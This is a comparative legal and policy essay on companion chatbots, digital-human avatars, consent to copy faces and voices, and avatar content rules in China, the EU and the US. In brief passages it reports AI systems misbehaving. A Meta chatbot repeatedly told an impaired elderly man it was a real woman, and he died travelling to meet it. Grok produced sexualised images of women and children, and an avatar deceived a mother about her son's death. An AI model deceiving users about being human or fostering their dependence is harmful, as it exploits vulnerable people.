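In the best-known trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to an engaging one (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They also assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

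People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people by the end of the study. This held for every type of voice and conversation. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The trial doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation and not the amount of use. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants used their chatbots for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens after two or three hours, when the Chinese and American reminders appear.

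In a two-week Chinese trial with 202 participants, Huang Feng (黄峰), Ding Huimin (丁慧敏) and colleagues (2025) gave some participants an AI counsellor that ran on GPT-4o. Compared with the control group, its users became less depressed, anxious and lonely in the short term. A human-like counsellor worked better against loneliness, while a less human-like one worked better against stress. So the human-likeness that regulators worry about may also be what comforts people. But the trial tested a counselling program, and two weeks is too short to tell whether people become dependent.

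A larger study from 2025 had less encouraging results. *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, reports randomized trials in which 3,532 people used models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Over time, people liked the relationship-seeking models less but still wanted to keep using them. This is fairly good evidence for treating dependence as a problem separate from enjoyment.

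Studies of actual companion users are more relevant but provide weaker evidence of cause. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively, disclosed a lot and had little support from other people. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. That survey had no comparison group, but a rule that made companions useless could deprive some of these people of help.

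Regulators can't tell from any of this how many users are harmed by companion services. Zhang Ying cites a 2026 review that found 36 mental-health crises involving chatbots in 71 news articles. Journalists report tragedies, not ordinary use, so the figure shows that serious harm happens but not how often.

### Can a reminder do harm?

In *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a chatbot is not human can harm them. Many people confide in a companion because they know it is software, which won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder gives them no new information. It may also emphasize to isolated users, when they feel worst, that no person is listening. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to see suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

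They rely mainly on research into how users describe their attachments, not on a trial of the reminders, so the danger is plausible but has not been measured.

Some people do mistake chatbots for humans, however. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old from New Jersey, had died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. Its messages had repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and had given him an address. A clear, repeated notice that he was talking to an AI might have helped him, or at least alerted his family.

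Reminders could also help people who already understand what a chatbot is. In 2022 Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts by Replika users on Reddit and found that some felt obliged to look after the chatbot's needs. None of the laws requires a notice to say that the program won't suffer if the user closes it, but that wording might relieve these users of their sense of duty.

Even harmless reminders may change little. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a pop-up that an online casino showed after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. About 1 percent of players who saw it stopped at that point, compared with about 0.1 percent before the casino introduced it. Companion services differ from gambling, but both reward people for continuing, so lawmakers shouldn't expect much from a pop-up alone.

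Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, makes a similar point in the People's Daily article. As conversations continue, children may care less about whether they are talking to a machine and more about whether it responds. Yao therefore thinks reminders don't prove that a platform has done its duty, and that regulators should also ask whether the product's design encourages dependence.

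If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, China's pop-up for dependent users is the most worrying of these reminders, because it singles out the people it may hurt most. New York's notice also reaches dependent users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, but it doesn't single them out. China's two-hour reminder mostly avoids the objection because it is about how long users have been on the service. A similar reminder would make sense for dependent users, perhaps with a suggestion to call a friend.

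### Xin's theory of the two systems

Xin's contrast between American choice and Chinese protection may explain these differences. She argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, so the state requires some procedures, such as a notice and a crisis referral, and otherwise leaves people alone. China, she says, requires companies to build social values into the product.

Much of the final Chinese text supports her argument, although her paper analysed the December draft. Article 8 makes damage to an adult's friendships part of a violation, which the New York and California companion laws do not. The rules on suicide also support her argument, since New York and California require companion services to refer the user to a professional service, while China requires them to involve a relative or another contact.

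Other provisions fit poorly with Xin's contrast between China and America. The timed reminders are procedures in both countries. China also partly protects the free choice that Xin associates with America. Its exit rule, which only China has, obliges the company to respect a user's decision to leave, and another rule bans manipulating people into unreasonable decisions.

The final text also moved away from what she describes by dropping the human takeover and replacing the advice to pause with advice to watch the time. It moved closer by naming flattery, which the draft's list of prohibitions, as Xin quotes it, did not mention.

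Xin's account of American values is weaker still, because her own history of SB 243 suggests that outside objections and legal risk shaped the law instead. The first version, from January 2025, required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines also use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was too weak to justify state intervention, and legislators removed the clause. They also removed compulsory outside audits after business groups complained about the cost. Xin adds that American courts treat computer code and platforms' selection of content as protected speech, which makes it risky to regulate design.

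California's legislators tried to regulate design, at least for children, but failed because of lobbying and doubts about the evidence. The state's 2026 law on children and chatbots brought back independent audits. This looks more like a political dispute whose outcome can change within a year than a settled belief in individual choice.

American courts can also consider claims about a companion app's design without a new statute. Duan and colleagues describe a Florida case over Character.AI in which a federal judge allowed product-liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the design was defective. Xin acknowledges that victims can sue over design defects but considers the burden of proof high.

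In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an August interview in Legal Affairs Reference about the final measures, Xin still sees clear values behind the Chinese rules. But she says that the balance between protecting users and respecting their autonomy remains unsettled, and that companies and regulators have yet to turn the principles into "executable and auditable technical code". Until they do, a Chinese company can much more easily show an inspector its pop-ups and emergency contact list than show that its chatbot doesn't flatter people too much.

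## Whose consent is needed to copy a face or a voice?

Laws on companion chatbots protect their users. Someone whose face or voice is copied may never have heard of the service, and needs a different kind of protection. Chinese law lets anyone, famous or not, object to a recognisable copy of themselves, and the draft rules on digital humans would let the internet regulator act too. The EU's AI Act requires deepfakes to be labelled but doesn't require the consent of the person copied, so Europeans have to rely on data protection law and national rules on images. Americans depend mostly on state laws, many of which apply only if the copy helps to sell something.

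### Separate consent, and what happens when someone withdraws it

Under Article 7 of the virtual-human draft, as Huang summarises it, any organisation or individual that uses a person's sensitive personal data to model a digital human must fully inform that person and obtain separate consent. Separate consent covers that particular use and is not bundled with other terms, so an actress who accepts a studio's general conditions has not agreed to an avatar. Huang also warns retailers not to assume that an endorsement contract lets them build one. If an agency signs contracts on a performer's behalf, the retailer must still work out how to get the performer's own consent.

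Chinese data law treats biometric data and all data about children under 14 as sensitive. Huang thinks facial features, voice data, movements and habits of speech will very probably count as sensitive when a company collects them to build a digital human. AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, writes that a guardian would have to approve the use of data about a child under 14.

Article 8 of the draft, according to AI CERTs, forbids companies to offer digital humans that are "highly similar" to an identifiable person without permission, including lookalikes that an artist draws without scanning anyone's face. The note on Mondaq likewise says the consent rules are likely to matter for lookalike spokespeople, and for training material that companies scrape from the internet. Regulators would have to decide how close a resemblance requires permission, since an invented face will sometimes resemble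 a real person by chance.

If the person withdraws consent, the company would have to delete the personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. AI CERTs adds that the company would also have to deregister the avatar. This second duty matters more to a business, because a retailer may have spent a year making a presenter's avatar familiar to customers, and the presenter could make it stop using the avatar by sending a message withdrawing her consent.

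The Civil Code gives the retailer more protection. Under Article 1022, someone who has licensed their image for a fixed term can end the contract early only with a legitimate reason and reasonable notice, and may have to pay for the other side's losses. But the Personal Information Protection Law lets people withdraw consent without giving a reason. Huang calls this tension between stable permission and the right to withdraw the point most worth attention in practice. He advises companies to agree in advance on the consequences of withdrawal, including what happens to old videos and to the parameters of any model trained on the performer. The parameters are the hardest to deal with because deleting the original recordings doesn't remove the voice from a model already trained on them.

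### What Chinese law already protects

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, already forbids making, using or publishing someone's image without their consent, with exceptions such as news reporting. Its definition of an image covers any outward likeness that can identify a particular person. Article 1019 expressly covers forgery by information technology, and Article 1023 extends the rules on images to voices as far as they fit.

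Courts had applied these rights to AI before the draft appeared. In *虚拟数字人系列之二*, He Jun (何军) and colleagues at Han Kun cite an "AI companion" case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model in April 2022. Users of an app had created companions with a public figure's name and pictures without consent. The company argued that the users had supplied the material, but the Beijing Internet Court held it liable because it had designed its product to encourage them to do so.

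The same court decided the country's first case on an AI-generated voice in April 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). A voice actress had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which gave recordings to a software firm. The firm used them to make a text-to-speech product that others sold. The court found that listeners could still recognise her in the synthetic voice by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but that didn't entitle it to license her voice for AI. The court ordered the media company and the software firm to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). The businesses that had resold or used the product without fault paid no damages.

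On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued national guidelines on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Under Article 4, judges should support a person who sues because someone used AI to generate a recognisable digital figure of them without consent and then used or published it. Judges should also support a person who sues because someone used their voice as training material to generate a recognisable imitation. A third rule covers harm to a person's reputation when someone makes the copy misbehave or tell lies.

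The guidelines forbid creating a recognisable replica of someone's face only if it is also used or published, but they forbid creating a recognisable synthetic voice even if it is never used or published. Xinhua's summary, that people may not "create or distribute" recognisable replicas, is therefore slightly too broad for faces. Bhatia (2026), in *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test*, a commentary for a company that sells deepfake detection, notices the difference and concludes that liability for voices begins with the training data. This is also slightly too broad, because someone who collects recordings but never produces a recognisable synthetic voice hasn't met the rule's condition.

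Article 4's rule on voices describes a model trained on the victim's own recordings, so it doesn't clearly cover a soundalike made from someone else's. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her, and the company said a different actress had recorded it. The Civil Code's more general protection might cover such a case.

Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the court issued the guidelines as judicial policy, which guides judges in applying existing statutes, and not as a new law or a formal judicial interpretation. The guidelines make ordinary fault the default basis for liability, so the person copied generally has to show that the defendant was at fault. That is easy against a fraudster who cloned a celebrity's face, but harder against a shop that rented an avatar and believed the supplier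 had permission.

Article 7 of the draft adds less to existing Chinese law than news reports suggested. The Personal Information Protection Law already requires separate consent for sensitive data and deletion after withdrawal, and the Civil Code already protects faces and voices. The draft would mainly make enforcement earlier and cheaper. Under the guidelines, a person can sue over a copied face only after someone has used or published the avatar, and has to pay for the lawsuit. The CAC could act when a company models a person without permission, before anyone has seen the result.

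Bhatia, citing the magazine Rest of World, reports that China's Guangzhou Internet Court heard about 700 cases of AI face theft in three years. ByteDance, Douyin's owner, removed more than 85,000 videos with unauthorised AI copies of faces or voices in the first months of 2026. Most people who find a copy of themselves evidently complain to the platform and never go to court.

### Avatars that fool identity checks

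The draft would also ban using digital humans to evade face recognition, voice recognition or other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*. For example, if a bank's app asks a customer to blink or turn their head, a criminal might try to pass the check by holding a moving copy of the customer's face up to the camera.

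Consent doesn't seem to excuse using a person's avatar to pass an identity check. If a delivery driver lends a friend his avatar so that the friend can pass the employer's face check, the driver has consented, but the friend has still evaded the check. The rule therefore protects the bank or employer running the check as much as the person copied.

The ban covers only authentication. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. No system had checked their faces, so under the draft a case like that would come under the separate ban on fraud. The EU's AI Act and the American laws on likeness have no matching rule on identity checks, so prosecutors in the EU and the US would use the ordinary laws on fraud, identity theft and unauthorised access to computers.

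### A European label without a veto

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires professional users to disclose a deepfake, but not to get the consent of the person shown. Suppose a supplement company makes a video in which a real nurse from Lyon recommends its pills, and labels it as AI-generated. The company has complied with Article 50 even if the nurse never agreed to appear. She can report a breach of the Act to the national regulator, but the Act doesn't entitle her to have a properly labelled video taken down. Bhatia likewise writes that a label satisfies the EU rule but is no defence to a Chinese claim, which depends on who appears in the picture.

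The nurse would be better protected under the General Data Protection Regulation. Her face and voice are personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for using them. Consent is one basis, but a company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if the person's rights don't outweigh them. An advertiser probably couldn't use this second basis, but a documentary maker might be able to, with help from the exemptions for journalism and art.

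European data law is weaker than China's in one respect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives biometric data special protection only when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely. A company that builds an avatar of someone wants to imitate that person, not identify them, so the stricter rule on explicit consent may not apply. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity, although someone who posts a deepfake publicly online can't normally use that exemption.

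Data protection law may make platforms liable for more than they expected. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* on an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a Romanian woman as offering sexual services and used her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the online marketplace was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement. The marketplace should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and checked that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent. The court didn't consider deepfakes, but its reasoning could apply to a fake sexual image on a similar site.

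National laws give people a more direct right:

- **Germany** has required consent to publish a person's picture since 1907, with exceptions for matters such as current events. In August 2025 a Berlin court also awarded 4,000 euros to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice.
- **France** makes it a crime to publish a deepfake of someone without consent, unless the fake is obvious or carries an express notice. A label therefore removes this particular offence, though the victim can still sue over the use of their image.
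- **Italy** created an offence in 2025 for people who cause unjust harm by spreading misleading AI-made images, videos or voices of someone without consent. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

In June 2025 Denmark's government announced cross-party support for changing copyright law so that people could stop others from publishing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. Performers would get a similar right over imitations of their performances. The consultation draft allowed satire and parody and set a start date of 31 March 2026, but parliament had not voted on the proposal by the end of 2025.

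The Danish proposal is close to China's rule on likeness because it protects everyone and doesn't depend on commercial use. Using copyright law is odd, because nobody creates their own face. But it is practical, because platforms already have staff and software for handling copyright complaints.

### American rights in a face and a voice

Older American laws on likeness grew out of advertising. California's Civil Code forbids using someone's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertisements without consent. New York has a similar rule for advertising and trade. These laws protect ordinary people as well as celebrities, but only against commercial use. A person whose face has no market value may recover too little in damages to pay a lawyer.

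Courts applying California law have also protected voices against imitation by humans. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford, which had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. The decision covers the deliberate imitation of a distinctive, widely known voice to sell something. It would help Johansson sue over a soundalike, but it would not help a teacher whose voice isn't widely known.

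Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice, including simulations of it. It makes people liable for knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public, and companies liable for supplying a tool whose primary purpose is to produce particular people's likenesses or voices without permission. The rule on tools probably covers a website that offers clones of named country singers, but not a general voice generator. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them.

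California and New York both have laws on contracts that let companies use digital replicas of performers. Since January 2025, a clause allowing such a replica has been unenforceable in California if three things are true: the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. New York's rule is similar. These laws have much the same purpose as China's requirement for separate consent, which is to stop companies from hiding permission for an avatar in a long contract. But in China a performer could apparently withdraw her consent later, while a performer in California who had a lawyer and signed a clear clause has no general right to do so.

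Senators and representatives of both parties reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. The bill would give every individual a national right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, whether or not the replicas are commercial. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. A living adult could license a replica for at most ten years at a time. Film studios, record companies, the actors' union and YouTube support the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability. If both houses don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

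### Sexual images and the 48-hour rule

The strictest rules in both Europe and America are those on sexual deepfakes. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

The EU responded through the Digital Omnibus, which added to the AI Act a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems whose providers haven't taken reasonable measures to prevent such output, with compliance due by 2 December 2026. This is the AI Act's only real rule requiring consent to use a person's likeness, and it doesn't protect the nurse in the pill advertisement because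 her image is neither sexual nor intimate. A 2024 directive on violence against women also requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, the publication of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI-made images that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from real ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the image caused it, and the Act excludes images on matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Making an image and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, so someone who runs an adult classmate's photograph through an undressing app and shows nobody the result has not broken this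 law.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and victims can't sue a platform under the Act. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, was written to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them.

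Civil liberties groups criticised the 48-hour rule before Congress passed it. The Act gives platforms immunity when they wrongly remove a picture in good faith, but exposes them to enforcement by the Commission if they wrongly keep one up. It also has no procedure for the person who posted the picture to reply. A cautious platform will therefore remove almost anything on request. This is a serious flaw, but victims have a stronger case for fast removal here than in most disputes about online speech, because strangers can copy an intimate image thousands of times in a weekend.

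China's and the EU's rules on likeness cover more kinds of image, but neither sets a comparable fixed deadline. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can report illegal content, and the platform must decide in a timely and careful manner and give reasons for a removal. In China, according to the People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), the new guidelines apply the Civil Code's notice-and-removal rule to generative AI. Once the victim gives notice, the AI company must promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping its system from generating the infringing content, or pay for the harm. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity, which some victims of sexual deepfakes will hesitate to provide.

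Chinese courts can also act before a trial. Liu Yan (刘言), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), reports a court official's example in which someone swaps a person's face into a sexual rumour. If waiting would cause harm that is difficult to repair, the victim can ask for an injunction against the user, the platform and the AI provider. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told China Central Television that such an order must not go beyond what is necessary. Unlike the American 48-hour rule, an injunction can apply to the AI provider. But the victim first has to find the image and persuade a judge.

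### Who can consent for the dead?

After her father died of cancer, Zhang Xinyu, a 47-year-old from Liaoning province, paid the company Super Brain to make an avatar that looks and sounds like him. She told AFP that talking to it online left her "fully recharged", though friends feared that she would never move on. The Star's *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'*, which carries AFP's report, also describes an elderly woman who chatted on a video call with an avatar of her son without knowing that he had died in a car accident. Her family had ordered the avatar from Super Brain. The company's founder, Zhang Zewei, called it a "well-intentioned lie" and said the company always obtains relatives' consent.

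Zhang's avatar of her late father seems lawful in China and would probably remain so under the draft, whose ban on virtual relatives protects only minors. The dead can't give separate consent, so the law relies on the family, which includes Zhang as his daughter. *The law of digital afterlife* (Cheng, 2025) explains that close relatives can seek remedies if someone uses a dead person's likeness without consent. Under the Civil Code, the spouse, children and parents come first, and other close relatives can sue only if none of them is alive.

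The September guidelines support such claims when an unauthorised avatar harms the dead person's name, image or reputation, but they don't resolve disputes within the family. If Zhang's mother had objected to the avatar, she and Zhang would have ranked equally under the Civil Code, and Article 4 doesn't specify whose permission counts. The law also doesn't require anyone to consider what the father would have wanted, unless he left instructions about his data.

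The other family's avatar would be in more trouble under the draft, because of the labelling rule rather than consent. If the family wronged anyone, it was the mother, and nobody copied her face or voice. The words "digital human" on the screen throughout the call would have made it very difficult to deceive her. Some people will think this rule is cruel to a frail woman, but a company allowed to hide a death from her at her family's request could hide other things too, and she can't object to a lie she doesn't know about.

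European law gives the dead little protection. The General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to them, although member states may add their own rules. In Germany, relatives control the publication of a person's pictures for ten years after death. Denmark's proposal would protect a person's likeness for 50 years after death. In most other cases, a family objecting to an avatar would have to show that it had harmed living people or lacked the label the AI Act requires.

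American states treat a dead person's likeness more like property. In California the rights last 70 years after death and cover only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because of their death. Since 2025, anyone who uses a digital replica of such a person in a film or recording without permission owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and satire. New York protects performers and other commercially valuable personalities for 40 years, and in December 2025 it strengthened the requirement to get heirs' permission for digital replicas. Tennessee protects everyone for ten years, and longer if someone keeps using the likeness commercially.

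Zhang's father would therefore have had no such right in California or New York unless his face had commercial value. This would have made no difference to Zhang, since a private avatar isn't an advertisement or a film, but it would matter if a stranger put him in a comic video. Even the families of famous people have had to appeal to companies' goodwill. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful clips.

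### Who can object to a copy?

| Law | Who has protection while alive | What the law restricts | After death |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Civil Code and 2026 guidelines | Everyone | Recognisable copies of a face or voice | Close relatives can sue |
| Virtual-human draft | Everyone | Modelling a person without separate consent | Close relatives can sue under the Civil Code |
| EU AI Act | Nobody has a right of consent, except over sexual images | Unlabelled deepfakes; systems that make sexual images without consent | Label still required |
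| EU data protection law | Everyone | Use of personal data without a legal basis, which need not be consent | None at EU level |
| Danish proposal of 2025 | Everyone | Publishing realistic imitations | 50 years |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Victims of intimate images | Publishing the image; failing to remove it in 48 hours | No specific rule |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Everyone | Commercial use and knowing publication; tools made for unauthorised copying | 10 years or more |
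| California | Everyone in advertising; performers in contracts | Commercial use; vague replica clauses | 70 years, if the likeness has commercial value |
| New York | Everyone in advertising and trade; performers in contracts | Commercial use; vague replica clauses | 40 years, for performers and valuable personalities |
| NO FAKES bill | Everyone | Unauthorised realistic replicas | Up to 70 years |

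Pupils might post a realistic AI video of their teacher drunk in class, with no nudity or advertising in it. In China she could sue over her image and probably her reputation, and ask for an injunction. In Germany she could object to the publication of her picture. In Tennessee she would have a claim under the ELVIS Act if the pupils knew they had no permission, subject to free speech protections.

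In California, the likeness laws in the table would not help her, because nobody is selling anything. She could sue for defamation or for being shown in a false light, but she would have to prove more than a lack of consent. The federal rule that gives platforms 48 hours to take a video down would not apply either, although it would if the pupils had shown her naked.

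## What may an avatar not say?

China's virtual-human draft restricts what avatars may say or show even when they resemble no real person. The restricted content ranges from telephone fraud to calls to overthrow the socialist system. American courts would strike down much of this list if a US legislature enacted it. The EU requires a label on most deepfakes and leaves other content rules largely to national law.

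### Bans, and duties to "prevent and resist"

According to Huang, Articles 11, 12 and 18 of the draft contain its main content rules. The strictest are outright bans. Nobody could use a digital human to generate or spread content that:

- endangers national security, incites subversion or undermines national unity;
- promotes terrorism, extremism or "historical nihilism";
- violates "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony;
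- is obscene or promotes gambling or violence;
- infringes other people's rights.

No single English account lists all of these. Digital Policy Alert's database entry on the draft's content rules, *China*, lists most of them. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, adds national unity, and Biometric Update adds historical nihilism.

The draft would also forbid false promotion, telephone and online fraud, and malicious attempts to make people spend money. According to Mondaq's note, false promotion is already illegal in China, so the clause mainly confirms that the ban also covers virtual salesmen.

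"Historical nihilism" is the Communist Party's term for views that contradict its version of history. According to CGTN, the draft also bans distorting the deeds of heroes and martyrs, which Chinese criminal law already punishes. In 2022 a court sentenced the former journalist Luo Changping to seven months in prison for a social media post mocking Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War. An avatar that mocked the soldiers in the same way would also break the draft's rules.

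The draft treats sexual suggestion, gore, horror, cruelty and incitement to discrimination more leniently, though English reports disagree about how much. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026), a China Daily report, describes a ban, whereas GDN Online writes that the draft "advised" providers to prevent and resist such content. Huang writes that companies must take measures to prevent and resist it, which is stricter than advice but weaker than a ban. On that reading, a company with no filter has broken the rule, but one whose avatar once makes a lewd joke has not necessarily done so.

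The CAC has used this distinction since 2020, when its rules on online content separated "illegal" from "harmful" information and listed sexual suggestion, gore and regional discrimination as harmful. The distinction gives companies some room for error, but the boundary is unclear in places. The draft lists violence as banned content and bloody violence as content to resist, so the producer of a digital human that hosts a horror game would have to guess which rule applied.

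### Content-direction management

Companies would also have to run a system of "content-direction management" (内容导向管理). The word for "direction" comes from Chinese media policy, in which journalists must keep to the correct "direction of public opinion". Article 4 of the deep synthesis provisions already applies this idea to AI, requiring services to uphold the correct political direction, direction of public opinion and values. The July 2026 draft of the general internet regulation would require the same of everyone who works in online information services.

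So besides deleting banned material, a company would need people and software to check whether its avatars' output was politically acceptable. Huang advises retailers that Article 15 requires technical tools combined with human review, staff in proportion to the size of the business, and logs. A shop would be wise, for example, to make sure in advance that its AI shopping host changes the subject if a viewer asks whether Taiwan is a country.

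Accounts differ on who must have such a system. Digital Policy Alert says services that distribute content, CTILS says digital human providers, and Digital Watch says providers and users. Huang also includes users, so a retailer that uses an avatar may not be able to rely on the platform's censors.

Besides algorithm filing, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" needs a safety assessment under existing national rules before it reaches the public. Since 2018, the rules on these assessments have covered forums, chat groups, short videos and livestreams. Huang warns that local offices of the CAC apply the phrase broadly. For the assessment, the company examines matters such as its identity checks, logs and ability to stop illegal information, and sends a report to the authorities.

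Developers may also have to pass an ethics review. In April 2026 ten Chinese agencies issued AI ethics measures that require outside experts to re-examine work on systems able to mobilise the public or guide "social consciousness". Duan and colleagues think large-scale virtual presenters and AI opinion leaders could be among these systems. A company can skip the expert review if another approval it needs already includes an ethics check.

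### Could China keep the consumer rules and drop the political ones?

The virtual-human draft bans subversion alongside its rules on labels, consent and the protection of children. The interaction measures go further and combine political bans and user protections in one list. According to Xinhua's report on the measures' first day in force, the list begins with content that endangers the state, continues with encouraging suicide and extracting state or personal secrets, and ends with flattery and emotional manipulation.

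On paper, a country could easily separate the labelling and consent rules from the limits on what an avatar may say. A "digital human" label works the same way whether or not the avatar may criticise the government. Another country could copy Article 13 and the consent rules and leave out the rest, and much of the EU and American law on deepfakes already resembles that.

However, deleting the political clauses would allow very little more speech in China, because avatars would still be subject to two existing rules. The general internet regulation has banned subversive content since 2000, and the deep synthesis provisions forbid using AI media to harm the "national image".

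The two sets of rules are harder to separate in practice because companies would use the same staff and logs to comply with both. The staff who look for investment fraud would also look for dissent, and the police could trace a critic using the logs that help a victim trace a fraudster. If Xin is right that China wants companies to build social values into AI, its officials wouldn't regard consumer protection and political control as separate projects.

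### The official case and the critics' case

The official argument starts with how realistic digital humans are. Du Cuilan of the national internet emergency centre told China Daily, as quoted by Biometric Update, that they are "highly deceptive and realistic" and could spread rumours, incite crime or induce people to spend. An analysis on the CAC's website, quoted by GDN Online, calls their governance a strategic problem for the security of cyberspace. Chen adds the risks of manipulated public opinion and of avatars that give medical advice or recommend shares without being qualified.

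These are good reasons for banning fraud, fake news and unlicensed medical advice, but they don't justify the ban on historical nihilism. The draft could forbid an avatar labelled "digital human" from giving an accurate account of a famine, even though this would deceive nobody.

A better argument for restricting what avatars say is that one person with a thousand avatars can make a fringe opinion look popular, even if each avatar has a label. But a government can forbid that without choosing which opinions are acceptable. State television's summary of the July 2026 draft of the general internet regulation describes such a rule, a ban on using many accounts to create false trends.

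Critics see the draft as extending censorship to avatars. Biometric Update writes that the draft also aims to preserve the government's tight control of information. The fullest criticism is of Chinese censorship in general. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay by the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, describes a system in which AI scans posts first and people decide the doubtful cases. The draft would require companies that run avatars to combine AI and human review in much the same way.

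Law also describes a weakness in that system. The more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its filters, while users keep inventing puns and code words. This weakness may protect human speech more than the speech of AI avatars, because a company can instruct its model to avoid a whole subject. The company then doesn't need to recognise every pun about that subject, and the model never produces the forbidden sentence for anyone to copy.

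An avatar can also protect the person behind it. In August 2024, after Venezuela's disputed election, journalists began presenting the news through two AI-generated anchors so that the police couldn't identify the reporters. In China, identity checks and logs would make that very risky, whatever the avatars said. This seems to me the critics' strongest point, because it concerns something that is possible with avatars but not with ordinary posts.

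### Why American courts reject most such bans

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting speech because it dislikes the content. If a law singles out speech by subject or message, courts normally apply *strict scrutiny*, a test that most laws fail. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would work.

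The First Amendment gives little or no protection to some kinds of speech, including fraud, defamation, obscenity and incitement to imminent lawless action. American legislators can therefore ban sellers from using avatars to lie about their products. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. The case concerned a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor.

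California tested these limits in 2024. In July, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it with his far larger audience without the label. Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes.

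One of them, AB 2839, banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content with malice, starting 120 days before an election. The law covered content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and let anyone who received such content sue. Parody was legal only with a label in letters as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls showed that the label would have filled the screen in his video.

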